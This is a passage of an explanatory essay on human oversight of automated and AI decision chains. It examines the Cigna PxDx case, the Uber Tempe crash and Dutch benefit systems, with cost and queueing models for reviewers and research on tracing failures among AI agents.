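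Drozd was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so he decided whether the allegations could support a case, not whether they were true. He also found that three plaintiffs could not sue over PxDx, because a Cigna medical officer had sworn that the system did not process their claims and they had no evidence to the contrary, though patients have little way of knowing which software handled their bills.

By August 2026 only two named plaintiffs remained in the California case, and another class action over PxDx was under way in Connecticut. The California parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposed 29 October as the deadline for the plaintiffs to apply to represent a wider class. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027.

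The defendants are Cigna companies, not the doctors who signed, so the reviewers have not taken the blame in this case. Their signatures instead allowed Cigna to argue that a medical director had decided each claim.

### How a reviewer can make a bad system acceptable

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) generalized this concern. Green surveyed 41 policies that called for human oversight and concluded that people are largely unable to do what the policies ask of them, and that the policies therefore give governments cover to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms. Officials can answer objections to a system by pointing to its human supervisor, and when the system does harm, the agency and the vendor can both blame that person.

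According to the EDPS, IBM's Watson for Oncology sometimes recommended unsafe cancer treatments, and its providers relied on oncologists to notice. Many of the doctors lacked the time or understanding to challenge its recommendations. The EDPS adds that organisations may test a system less thoroughly if they expect people to catch its mistakes, so adding a reviewer could increase the number of errors that reach patients.

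Green proposes to reverse the burden of proof. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works, and the public could then review and reject the proposal before the algorithm was used. His argument is convincing where a signature changes the legal position, as it can under data protection law, but weaker as a general case against reviewers. The pharmacists in the pill experiment caught most of the planted errors, and removing them would have made patients less safe. Green's survey also can't show how many agencies would have abandoned a bad system if they couldn't have promised oversight.

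### The moral crumple zone and the death in Tempe

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human operator of a complex automated system can protect the system in a similar way. When something goes wrong, the nearest person takes the blame, even if they had little control over what happened, and the technology and its makers keep their reputations.

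The usual example is the first pedestrian death involving a self-driving car. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over if the software failed.

The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in 2019. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the label changed, it discarded her previous positions, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians outside crossings. The software identified an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, but it suppressed braking for a second because Uber had added a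 delay to prevent false alarms. The first warning sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit her.

This was a small chain inside one vehicle, in which detection fed classification, which fed prediction, which fed braking. Vasquez was the last link, and she had no way to see that the earlier ones were failing. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. Some months before, it had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.

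But Vasquez could see the road and could brake. The investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, which was streaming a television show, and could probably have avoided the crash if she had been paying attention. Her lawyers said that she was only listening to the show and had been checking work messages on another phone. The Board named her distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, Uber's weak supervision of its drivers, and Arizona's lax oversight of testing as contributing factors.

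Vasquez was the only person to face criminal charges. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death, and in March 2019 a prosecutor announced that there was no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

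Elish's idea fits the criminal case well but not the whole outcome. Uber settled with the family, so the company bore financial liability even though only Vasquez, the driver, bore criminal blame. She was also at fault in an ordinary sense, unlike a person given twenty seconds to stop a drone. The outcome was still unfair, because prosecutors could punish her for inattention that decades of research had made predictable, while the company that had predicted it badly, removed her colleague and delayed the brakes was never charged.

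### Whether better design would fix it

Defenders of human review reply that these cases show bad arrangements, not a flaw in the idea. The EDPS takes roughly this position. Drawing on work by Sterz and colleagues (2024), it lists four necessary conditions for effective oversight:

- the system gives the operator a means to intervene and override it;
- the operator has access to the information needed to understand and evaluate its decisions;
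- the operator has agency, and so can in practice override a decision when appropriate;
- the operator has "fitting intentions", meaning a commitment to the purpose of the oversight.

Three cases fit the reply. According to ProPublica, Cigna's doctors did not look at the information they needed. In Poland, an algorithm sorted unemployed people into three groups between 2014 and 2019, and job advisers were formally allowed to change the result. The EDPS reports that these advisers were overworked and undertrained, and that some managers discouraged or forbade changes, so the advisers lacked agency. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, targets rewarded staff for the number of debt notices they issued, which worked against their having fitting intentions.

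Reviewers find it hard to maintain good intentions without their employer's support. The EDPS describes a study by the European Commission's research centre of 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. They were no more likely to follow fair AI recommendations than unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A bank that wants its reviewers to overturn unjust loan refusals would have to make clear that it will not punish them for the lost profit.

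The radiologists' results are harder for the defenders to explain. The radiologists seem to have met all four conditions, since they could ignore the suggestion, had the mammogram in front of them, were under no pressure to agree, and had no evident reason to want a wrong answer. Yet even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the readings right when the suggestion was wrong. Anthropic's testers could also read the dangerous command and refuse it. The conditions may be necessary, as the EDPS says, but they are not sufficient to ensure that a reviewer catches errors.

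A defender of human review could propose changing its design, for example by having reviewers decide before they see the machine's answer. Kim and colleagues summarise conflicting evidence on this. In one experiment, physicians made more accurate diagnoses when they saw the advice after making their own judgement. In another, veterinary radiologists did better when they saw it first, because they rarely changed their minds after committing to an answer.

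Another option is to add a second reviewer. If two pharmacists each miss 23.3% of wrong packages and their misses are independent, only 5.4% of wrong packages will get past both. Where independence matters, the EDPS recommends hiding the first reviewer's answer from the second, because a pharmacist who sees a colleague's approval has one more reason to agree.

Airports counter screeners' boredom by inserting fictional images of weapons among the real X-rays at unpredictable times. The machine then shows screeners whether they caught them. Screeners stay alert because a threat might appear at any moment, and their employer learns how many they miss. A pharmacy could do the same with deliberately wrong prescriptions that never leave the building.

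Providing these measures, like providing time and authority, is the organisation's job, not the reviewer's. If the defenders are right that failures come from bad design, whoever designed the review should usually answer for the errors it misses, and the reviewer should answer only for carelessness that the design did not encourage. Planted errors would also provide the evidence Green wants before an agency relies on oversight. For example, if a clinic planted 100 wrong prescriptions in the queue and its pharmacists stopped 14, it could no longer honestly call their approval a safeguard.

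## What human review costs and where in the chain to spend it

A clinic whose pharmacists miss most planted errors can give them more time for each prescription or fewer prescriptions to check. Either way, it has to hire more people or leave some prescriptions unchecked.

### A day's budget for the prescription chain

Suppose the prescription chain handles 10,000 cases a day and, as in the earlier calculation, gets about 776 of them wrong. A reviewer who can see the whole file takes six minutes per case. Reviewing every case would take 1,000 hours a day, or 125 people working eight-hour shifts. If they catch 70% of the errors, they stop 543 and miss 233.

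Alternatively, software could flag the riskiest tenth of the cases. If those 1,000 cases contain 60% of the errors, or 466, then 12.5 reviewers who catch 80% of those errors will stop 373. That leaves 403 errors, most of them in cases that nobody reviewed.

The cheaper plan stops more than two-thirds as many errors with a tenth of the reviewer hours. If a reviewer costs $80 an hour, the first 100 hours cost $8,000, or about $21 for each error stopped. The other 900 hours cost $72,000 and stop only 170 more errors, at about $420 each. Those extra hours may still be worth paying for, since a wrong prescription can kill someone.

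The quality of the flags matters most. Even perfect reviewers would leave 310 errors under the cheaper plan, because those errors are in the 9,000 unflagged cases. If the software flagged cases at random, 714 errors would remain. The cheaper plan would match full review if the flagged tenth contained 87.5% of all errors.

The detection rate is higher for flagged cases because nearly half of them are wrong, which should keep reviewers alert. If reviewers caught only 70% of those errors too, 450 would remain. Under full review, each ten-point change in the detection rate changes the number of remaining errors by about 78.

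Cutting each review to three minutes would halve the staff to 62.5, but if detection fell to 50%, 388 errors would remain. The clinic would then have five times as many reviewers as under the flagged plan and almost as many errors.

Both plans also assume that reviewers see the whole file. Pharmacists who see only the package can catch at most 380 of the errors. At 70% detection, 125 of these pharmacists would leave 510 errors, more than 12.5 reviewers with the file would leave. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in software, where reviewers often don't know why someone made a change. It proposes that AI agents carry this context from stage to stage while people still make the key decisions.

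Reviewers also reject correct work. If they wrongly rejected 2% of correct prescriptions, full review would hold up 184 patients a day, compared with 11 under the flagged plan.

Selective review has worked in breast screening. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* (Heydari, 2026) describes the MASAI trial, in which AI helped decide whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram and also helped them detect cancers. Compared with two radiologists working without AI, this cut the reading workload by 44.3% and found cancer at a similar rate. The trial is good evidence for dropping some second checks, but every mammogram still had at least one human reader, so it is much weaker evidence for letting nine in ten cases through with no human review.

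### What happened when one company doubled its output

The budget assumes a fixed 10,000 cases, but automation can increase the number of things to review. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by the number of pull requests merged. A pull request is a proposed change to the company's code that a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

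Active developers each opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

The company coped mainly by automating reviews. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewer checked rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical human reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many without comment as before. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 by the end, and the number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99.

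He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the automated reviewers were good enough, or the lost human reviews had not been catching many problems. But these measures miss outages, hidden defects and code that will be hard to maintain, so problems may only appear later.

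The study covers one company with unlimited AI budgets, where developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily. In a more cautious estimate, the researchers compared each developer's change with that of colleagues in the same month and found a gain of 1.46 times rather than 2.09. They regard their results as an upper bound for the industry.

Public code shows a similar but less uniform pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers AI projects from 224 organisations. Humans reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the median gap between these and pull requests that did was 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the figures by contributor removes the gap, so a few heavy users probably account for it. The review rate among "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, fell from about 50% in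 early 2024 to below 30%.

### Why faster drafts can mean longer queues

In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) use queueing theory to explain how AI can save time on the average task and still make people wait longer. In their model, cases arrive at random and wait for one human team. The team either does each case itself or reviews an AI draft, which takes almost no time to produce. Some errors in the drafts escape review and return later as extra work.

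For a team that can supply one hour of attention per hour, the average wait before anyone starts on a case is

W = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × m.

Here m is the average human time a case takes, including any later rework, ρ is the share of the team's time that is occupied, and c² is the variance of the human time per case divided by the square of its average. The first factor is 1 when the team is busy half the time, 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%. Because of the second factor, waits are longer when case times vary more, even if the average is the same.

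In the paper's example, a case takes an average of an hour by hand, with little variation (the squared coefficient of variation, c², is 0.10). With AI, each case takes half an hour to review, but 15% come back and need an average of about two hours and 20 minutes more. The average time per case falls to 51 minutes, but c² rises to 1.25. If one case arrives every two hours on average, the average wait before work starts is 33 minutes by hand and 42 minutes with AI.

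AI shortens the wait only when more than about 0.76 cases arrive per hour, because saving time helps most when a team is nearly overloaded. At 0.9 cases an hour, the wait is almost five hours by hand and just over three with AI.

The wait does not include the work itself, which at the lower load brings the total to about 93 minutes with or without AI. In this example, then, the faster drafts save no time but do little harm. Rarer and more serious failures would do much more harm. If only 5% of cases came back but each needed seven hours, the average work per case would still be 51 minutes, but the wait would be about 80 minutes. A manager who looked only at the average would not notice the longer wait.

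AI can also help an overloaded team keep up, but only if review plus expected rework takes less human time than doing the job by hand. If 1.1 cases arrived per hour in the paper's example, at least 61% would have to go through AI to keep the backlog from growing indefinitely.

This is a mathematical model of a single team, and Bartolucci and Vivo have not tested it in an actual workplace. But it does show a flaw in the budget, because the 125 reviewers would be busy 100% of the time, and the formula then gives an infinite wait. The clinic would need 139 reviewers to keep them busy only 90% of the time.

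### When a case is worth checking

The same model yields a rule for choosing cases. A reviewer should check one only if the probability of an error is greater than

θ/(κK).

K is the loss if an error escapes, and κ measures how quickly review removes the risk. θ is the cost of an hour of the reviewer's time, including the delay for everyone else in the queue.

Suppose an escaped error costs $500 and six minutes of review removes 80% of the risk, which makes κ about 16 per hour. On a quiet day, an hour of review costs only $80 for the reviewer's time, so the threshold is 80/(16 × 500), or 1%. The unflagged cases in the budget are wrong 3.4% of the time, so they are worth checking. On a busy day, an hour of review might also delay waiting patients, at a cost of $320. The threshold then rises to 5%, so the unflagged cases go through unchecked.

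Flagged cases get less attention too. The optimal review time for a case with error probability p is ln(κKp/θ)/κ hours. For a flagged case, that falls from about 14 minutes on the quiet day to 8 on the busy one.

Reviewers who check less when busy may therefore be making the best use of too little time. Checking less is still dangerous if difficult cases arrive at busy times. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's simulations, risky drafts became more common and the threshold rose from about 11% to 33%.

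The answer also depends on whose losses the clinic counts. If a contract lets the clinic pass nine-tenths of the damages to another company, the clinic may treat a $500 error as a $50 one. Its quiet-day threshold would then be 10% instead of 1%, and it would stop checking cases that are worth checking from the patient's point of view. Whoever decides how many reviewers to hire should bear the full cost of the errors those reviewers miss.

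### Which links to check first

An organisation with a fixed budget must also choose which links to check. In *Sherlock*, Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) studied this by planting faults in more than 100 workflows that used language models for reasoning, mathematics and coding tasks. They changed a link's instructions, removed information from earlier links or replaced its output with a faulty one. They then reran everything downstream and measured how much worse the final answer became. They collected more than 15,000 runs.

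Faults at the last link did the most damage, because nothing after it could repair them. Faults at the first link did the next most, since a misread instruction can misdirect the whole chain. Later links often corrected faults in the middle, but links that combined many inputs were more vulnerable. The researchers therefore check the last link, then the first, then the middle links, starting with those that have the most inputs.

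Their checkers are automated, yet adding just one made a task take up to 28.9 times as long and cost up to 53.2 times as much.

The reasoning behind the ranking applies to human reviewers better than the ranking itself does. It makes sense to spend money where nobody downstream will repair a fault. But following the ranking literally would send the first reviewer to watch the drone, which adds only 188 of the 776 errors and never changes the drug. The pharmacy's link is the last one that determines what the patient swallows.

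The fault tests measure only how much damage a failure does, but where to put a reviewer also depends on how often each link fails. If the diagnosing agent fails three times as often as the pharmacy's agent, it should get the first reviewer unless a pharmacy failure does more than three times as much damage as a diagnostic failure.

Human reviewers also lack two advantages of software checkers. A program can check the thousandth case as thoroughly as the first, and its designers can give it the full history at any link in the chain. These human limits support the two reviews suggested earlier, one by a clinician who sees the patient and one by a pharmacist who sees the clinician's reasons.

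The clinic could test this choice before hiring anyone. If it planted 100 wrong diagnoses in simulated cases and 90 led to the wrong drug, it would know that the later systems in the chain correct few of these errors.

The best stage to review can also change. In Heydari's simulation, reviewing a stage improves both the reviewer's skill and the AI, so the next hour of review may be more useful at another stage. Moving reviewers as these improvements occurred worked better than the best schedule fixed in advance, and a simple priority rule kept almost all of the benefit.

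### Calling an expert when the chain is stuck

A specialist can find the step that caused a bad result, as well as approve or reject the result itself. Suppose an automatic check finds that a dose is too high. The fault could be in the diagnosis, the prescription or the pharmacy's reading of the message. Redoing only the last step may preserve an earlier mistake, while redoing every step wastes good work. A doctor could identify which step to redo, but other cases may need her time too.

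Zhou, Zhang and Peng (2026), in *Diagnosis and Recovery in AI Workflows with Scarce Expert Capacity*, modelled when a system should ask an expert and when it should first attempt a repair. They found that hiring more experts can reduce the hours of expert work. If a clinic has one doctor, its system may ask her about all 100 stuck cases while she is free, because she could be busy later. With two doctors, the system can let the agent try first. If the agent repairs 60 cases, only 40 need a doctor.

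In some of the simulations, however, a larger pool of experts led to more requests before any attempt at repair. Managers therefore can't rely on last year's requests to predict a larger team's workload.

The practical gain was small in the paper's most realistic test, which combined repairs of 177 software defects with a simulated queue for experts. Compared with automated repair alone, selective use of experts increased the share of tasks finished on time by 3.27 percentage points and net value by 1.85%, though the gain in net value was uncertain across projects. Letting an agent try first is also safe only while the package is still in the pharmacy and a reliable check can show whether the repair worked. Zhou and colleagues treat any mandatory approval as a separate step.

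### What California counted

Official estimates help little with any of these budgets. Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, estimated the cost of California's draft privacy rules. Under these rules, businesses that use automated systems for significant decisions would have to notify people, let them opt out and give them access to information about the system.

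The economists assumed four to six hours of work a day for 60 working days at a software developer's rate of $91.14 an hour, or $21,874 to $32,810 per business. They did not know how many businesses the rules would affect, so they averaged three scenarios, ranging from 13,082 to 52,326 businesses. The estimated cost was $835 million in the first year and between $125 million and $250 million a year after that.

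The estimate has no separate figure for reviewers' time, although review could become a substantial cost. According to the National Law Review, a business need not offer an opt-out if people can appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. Businesses that already use such systems have until 1 January 2027 to issue the required notices, the law firm Fisher Phillips reports.

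Suppose a business makes 100 such decisions a day, 1% of people appeal, and each appeal takes half an hour to review. At $80 an hour, the reviews would cost $14,600 a year, roughly half to two-thirds of the economists' estimate of total first-year costs. A business with 10,000 decisions a day would pay $1.46 million a year.

A later official estimate, the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement*, puts the cost of the whole package at $4.8 billion over ten years, with ongoing costs of $20,431 a year for a typical business. That total also covers cybersecurity audits and risk assessments, and the statement does not separate the cost of the rules on automated decisions. The benefit it quantifies is a reduction in cybercrime, so it does not estimate the benefit of having a reviewer correct a wrongful refusal.

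### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had several serious outages in a week. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* reports that one lasted six hours and left millions of customers unable to check out or use their accounts. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes an internal briefing note, seen by the Financial Times, that described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors.

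According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it had no such requirement, that only one of the incidents was related to AI, and that none involved AI-written code. Wharton adds that the company blamed an engineer who had acted on inaccurate information.

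The case is therefore poor evidence that companies have started to require human sign-off after failures. If Amazon's account is right, requiring approval for AI-written code would not have prevented any of the outages. A reviewer would have had to check the information the engineer relied on.

A rule like the one in the reports would also take up a lot of senior engineers' time. An engineer who signs off for five colleagues, each making ten changes a week, has 50 changes to review. At 20 minutes each, that takes about 17 hours a week. If AI doubles the number of changes, reviewing them takes about 33 hours and leaves little time for other work.

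### The harm done by waiting

Human review delays patients as well as costing money, and a patient whose prescription is correct gains nothing from the wait. If the clinic hired 120 reviewers instead of 125, they could check 9,600 cases a day, and the backlog would grow by 400 daily. After 30 days, 12,000 prescriptions would be waiting, and a new patient would wait a day and a quarter.

A delay like that can cancel the benefit of review. Suppose a day's wait seriously harms one patient in 1,000, and 5% of wrong prescriptions do equally serious harm. Extending review from the flagged cases to the other 9,000 would stop another 170 errors and spare eight or nine patients, but if it also delayed those 9,000 prescriptions by a day, it would harm nine. With enough staff to keep the wait to an hour, the same review would be clearly worthwhile.

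Delay is also easier to overlook than error. A tenant who is evicted while her valid benefit claim waits for review does not appear in the agency's error rate, which may even be improving. An agency that requires human review should therefore publish waiting times as well as mistakes, and answer for both. California's SB 1120 requires insurers to use a clinician and also limits how long they can take.

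A benefits agency can reduce the harm by immediately paying the claims its software approves and having staff check only the refusals. If the software approves 800 of 1,000 claims, staff review only 200 and most claimants don't wait. But the agency will pay some people by mistake, and demanding the money back can cause hardship.

This works less well for medicines, because a wrong approval can poison someone. A pharmacy could still dispense two days' supply of a low-risk drug while a pharmacist checks the rest. Ro and colleagues similarly let later software steps run during a check and redo them if the check fails, which cut running time by up to 48.7%. But a pharmacy that finds a mistake can't just discard the bad work as software can, because it has to reach the patient before she takes the next dose.

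## Whether a failure can be traced and undone

A pharmacy that has to warn a patient about a mistake before her next dose knows whom to call. If the mistake began with the diagnosis, someone must also trace it there and correct every other record and decision based on that diagnosis. Dutch government agencies had this problem long before AI agents existed. They began automating decisions in the 1970s and gradually linked their systems into chains.

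The closest field study of such chains is the doctoral thesis that Marlies van Eck, a Dutch lawyer, completed in 2018 and summarised in English in *Automated Administrative Chain Decisions & Legal Protection* (2019). She studied financial decisions that a computer makes from other organisations' data, without direct human involvement. These decisions then influence another agency's decision. Her findings describe the agencies as they worked at that time.

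### Van Eck's two Dutch chains

Van Eck divided each automated decision into five elements:

- collecting the information;
- applying the decision rules programmed into the system;
- making the decision in an individual case;
- feedback, when the person objects, complains or goes to court;
- passing the decision on to other agencies, which build their own decisions on it.

Her first case was child benefit, which the Social Insurance Bank (SVB) pays. When parents registered their first baby with the municipality, the SVB received the data and automatically sent them a link to an application form. If they corrected the data, an employee investigated. The computer handled 77% of applications without human involvement. Staff helped with the rest, because information was missing, the situation was too unusual to program, or something suggested fraud. After the SVB granted the benefit, its system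 made most later decisions automatically until the child turned 18. SVB's *Child benefit algorithms* confirms that the agency still uses algorithms to determine entitlement.

Her other case was income tax, where the tax administration's system produced 90% of assessments without human involvement. Its software flagged some returns as hard cases, but staff dealt with only some of these, mostly those with a high fraud risk. An honest taxpayer in unusual circumstances could therefore have a return flagged without anyone looking at it.

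The tax administration also recorded an official income figure for each person, which other agencies had to use in certain decisions. An employee who did not file a return received no formal decision about this figure. She could challenge it only when another agency used it, for example to set a benefit.

### When a court reverses the first decision

Some parents who receive child benefit can also claim a child budget, an extra payment from the tax administration's benefits office. Receiving child benefit is the first condition, so if the SVB refuses it, the claim for child budget fails as well. If the SVB was wrong, the benefits office can apply its own rules correctly and still refuse a family that should have been paid.

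Suppose the SVB refuses a family child benefit because of an error in the municipal register, and the benefits office therefore withholds the family's child budget of €200 a month. Fifteen months later, a court quashes the refusal. Dutch law then treats the refusal as if it had never existed, and the SVB pays the missing child benefit, which van Eck found it could do without difficulty. But by then the benefits office has withheld €3,000. Van Eck found that the next agency in a chain could be reluctant to revise its past decisions because it feared unforeseen consequences in its own IT systems.

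Van Eck called the passing on of decisions a weak link in people's legal protection, because an objection could not undo all the consequences. The agency that made the first decision did not regard the later effects as its responsibility, and agencies did not systematically consider how several decisions together affected a person. For example, a law might treat a person's household on 1 January as her household for the whole year. If a woman separates on 2 January, that simplification may do her very little harm if one agency uses it, but much more if four do.

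The decision rules were the other weak point. The SVB did not provide its rules, and van Eck found that the part of the tax system's rules she examined was unsuitable for checking against her legal standards. Citizens therefore could not fully contest a decision, and judges could not fully determine whether it was lawful. As she told Data&Privacyweb (2021), a computer can work only with hard standards, but the law also contains many open ones. Someone has to turn a word such as "reasonable" into a rule the program can follow, and nobody outside the agency could see how they had done it.

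If a citizen asked for an explanation, the agency would probably reconstruct the decision. A reconstruction can show that the result was legally defensible, but it is weak evidence of what the program did. The benefits office had a further difficulty because it had not applied the rules that led to the first refusal. The bank that could not explain SCHUFA's score had much the same problem.

The study covers two processes and does not estimate how many families lost money this way. It also found that the SVB's telephone staff had the authority and tools to solve many problems immediately, while people who phoned another agency about income tax could not get immediate personal help.

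### What has changed in the Netherlands

The childcare benefits scandal made these weaknesses a national issue. For years, the tax administration used a risk-detection algorithm to pursue suspected fraud. According to *System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023), the administration wrongly treated an estimated 26,000 people as deliberate frauds and drove many parents into financial and emotional destitution. Van Eck told Radboud Recharge that if parents could not produce the correct invoices quickly enough, the authorities demanded that they repay all their benefits almost immediately.

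Better records would not have prevented all of this. In Erasmus Magazine's *The benefits affair is also the consequence of a societal trend* (2021), the public administration expert Martijn van der Steen said that managers, ministers and parliament had all pushed for a tough approach to fraud. The scandal is therefore clearer evidence of the harm a harsh policy can do through automated systems than of the effect of a faulty handover. But during her research, van Eck had struggled to find anyone who could answer for such a system. People assumed the computer was right and kept referring her to someone else they thought was responsible.

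The government has moved slowly on rules for algorithms, and in July 2025 it announced more research instead of specific legislation. PONT Data&Privacy's *Bill strengthening safeguard function Awb* (2025) examines a more general bill, not yet law in August 2025, to amend the General Administrative Law Act. Each decision would have to include contact details through which people could reach a knowledgeable official with access to the file. Agencies would have to give reasons that people can understand and let them see the relevant documents while preparing an objection. Agencies would also have more freedom to correct obvious errors, which the article suggests could include faulty data links.

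The bill could improve access to decision rules if courts ruled that comprehensible reasons must explain how the algorithm works. PONT Data&Privacy argues for that reading, but the government's explanation of the clause does not mention algorithms. The bill seems to do less about decisions that one agency passes on to another. It would help the SVB correct its own refusal, but none of the changes the article describes would specifically require the benefits office to reopen the child budget claim.

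A parent may also need to go to two courts. Verboeket and van den Brink (2026) explain in *Netherlands* that an administrative court hears challenges to individual decisions, while a civil court hears challenges to the use of the algorithm itself. The government now has a public Algorithm Register, which shows a system's risk category and whether anyone has assessed its impact. The register can help a parent find out that an algorithm exists, but she would need the agency's own records to learn what it did in her case.

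### Finding the faulty step in a chain of agents

AI agents that work in text leave a transcript, which should make their failures easier to trace than those of a 40-year-old benefits system. Researchers call tracing these failures "failure attribution". *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the target as the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure. It measures separately how often a model finds the right step and how often it finds the right agent. Suppose the pharmacy's agent acts at steps 4, 7 and 9 and makes the decisive mistake at step 7. An investigator who chooses step 9 has found the right agent, which may be enough to identify the company to question, but a programmer relying on that answer would look for the fault in the wrong place.

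Much of this research builds on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failures, each with one decisive step marked by experts. In early tests, language models chose the right step about as often as random guessing would. Newer models have done somewhat better but are still unreliable. In *ReCast* (2026), a Qwen3.5 model examined transcripts step by step, and its first answer was correct in about 17% to 32% of cases, depending on the test.

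Part of the difficulty may be that many failures have no single decisive step. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently examined 289 transcripts of agents doing research and general assistant tasks. Of the steps that at least one expert blamed, all three blamed 16.2%, two blamed 27.8%, and only one blamed 56.1%. The experts could disagree because they had different ideas of how the agents should have done the task. For instance, one might think an agent should have searched the web first, while another would accept its decision to start by writing code.

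The researchers therefore ranked the steps by how many experts had blamed them and asked models to produce a similar ranking. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on short transcripts, averaging eight steps, compared with 0.31 for random guessing. On transcripts averaging 33 steps, it scored 0.44, compared with 0.13. The best combinations of three different models did slightly better, at 0.82 and 0.50.

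According to In and colleagues, earlier benchmarks made models look worse than they are. This is persuasive, because a benchmark with one approved answer penalises a model for choosing a step that a competent expert would also have blamed. But the models still ranked the steps much less accurately in long transcripts, where people most need help. The disagreement among experts also matters for liability. A company has little excuse if all three experts blamed its agent's step, but if only one did, it could reasonably call another expert in its defence.

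Tracing failures by hand is slow. Each expert needed about 31 minutes for a longer transcript. If tracing a wrong prescription took as long, assigning one investigator to each of the 776 daily errors in the earlier example would take about 400 hours a day, or 50 people working full time. A clinic could probably investigate only the serious cases and a sample of the others.

Automated investigators would reduce that cost, but their test results may be too optimistic. Researchers often create test cases by planting errors, and planted errors can leave clues that real ones do not. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found such clues in Who&When Pro, a later benchmark. A simple classifier that read one turn at a time matched GPT-4.1 overall on another benchmark, AFTraj, but only because it was better at finding planted errors. It was worse on failures that agents had produced themselves. A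 clinic that plants wrong prescriptions to test its pharmacists should likewise make the planted errors resemble real ones.

Real failures can also have several causes. *POIROT* (2026) introduces a benchmark called BLAME, which plants faults in a clinical rehabilitation system and a trading system. An investigator must say whether each agent was faulty, and one wrong answer makes the whole diagnosis wrong. This test is demanding, because an investigator that judged each of four agents correctly 90% of the time, independently, would get all four right in only about 66% of cases (0.9⁴). But a clinic that fixed only one of two faults might wrongly believe its chain was safe.

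### When the right answer is known

Tracing a failure is much easier if someone knows the correct output at each step. Barrak, whose planner, executor and critic answered multiple-choice questions, could compare every model's answer with the answer key. When the final answer was wrong, Barrak attributed the error to the critic if it had changed the executor's correct answer to a wrong one. Barrak attributed it to the executor if it had changed the planner's correct answer to a wrong one and the critic had not corrected it. Otherwise, Barrak attributed the error to the planner.

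This rule is clear but can be unfair. If the planner and the executor made separate mistakes, it assigns blame only to the planner. In the prescription chain, a wrong diagnosis would put all the blame on the clinic, even if the pharmacy had also chosen a dangerous dose. The clinic would not have an answer key either, and might learn the correct diagnosis only when a hospital tested the patient weeks later. Barrak suggests substitutes for an answer key, such as separate checking agents or, for software, automated tests.

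The same experiments compared simple handovers with structured ones, in which each model passed on its answer in a consistent format that the system checked. Structured handovers raised accuracy on programming questions from 61% to 98% with a Claude model in all three roles, and on a set of exam questions from 57% to 77% with GPT-4o in all three. On logic questions, most results changed by less than three percentage points, and a few combinations did slightly worse with structure. A good handover format can therefore prevent some failures as well as help people investigate them. However, one Gemini model working alone got 99% of the programming questions right.

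### What a record of a handover must hold

The companies' separate logs would not be enough to investigate the overdose described earlier, in which the pharmacy's agent mistook a daily total of 30 mg for a single dose. An investigator would need a record like this:

| Part of the record | Possible entry | Question it would help answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who delegated to whom | The clinic's agent to the pharmacy's agent | Did the clinic choose this pharmacy? |
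| The task and its limits | Dispense this drug and ask before replacing it | Did the pharmacy's agent do only what it was asked? |
| The exact message | "30", with no unit or schedule | Did the clinic label the dose? |
| Software and rule versions | The pharmacy's dosing rules, updated the day before | Did an update change how the agent read the number? |
| What the receiver checked | The drug against the allergy list, but not the total daily dose | Did a check miss the overdose, or did no such check exist? |

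The record of software and rule versions would address part of van Eck's complaint about decision rules, if the pharmacy kept the old version and let investigators see it. The record of checks matters because "approved" alone does not show whether the pharmacy's agent checked the dose or only the patient's name.

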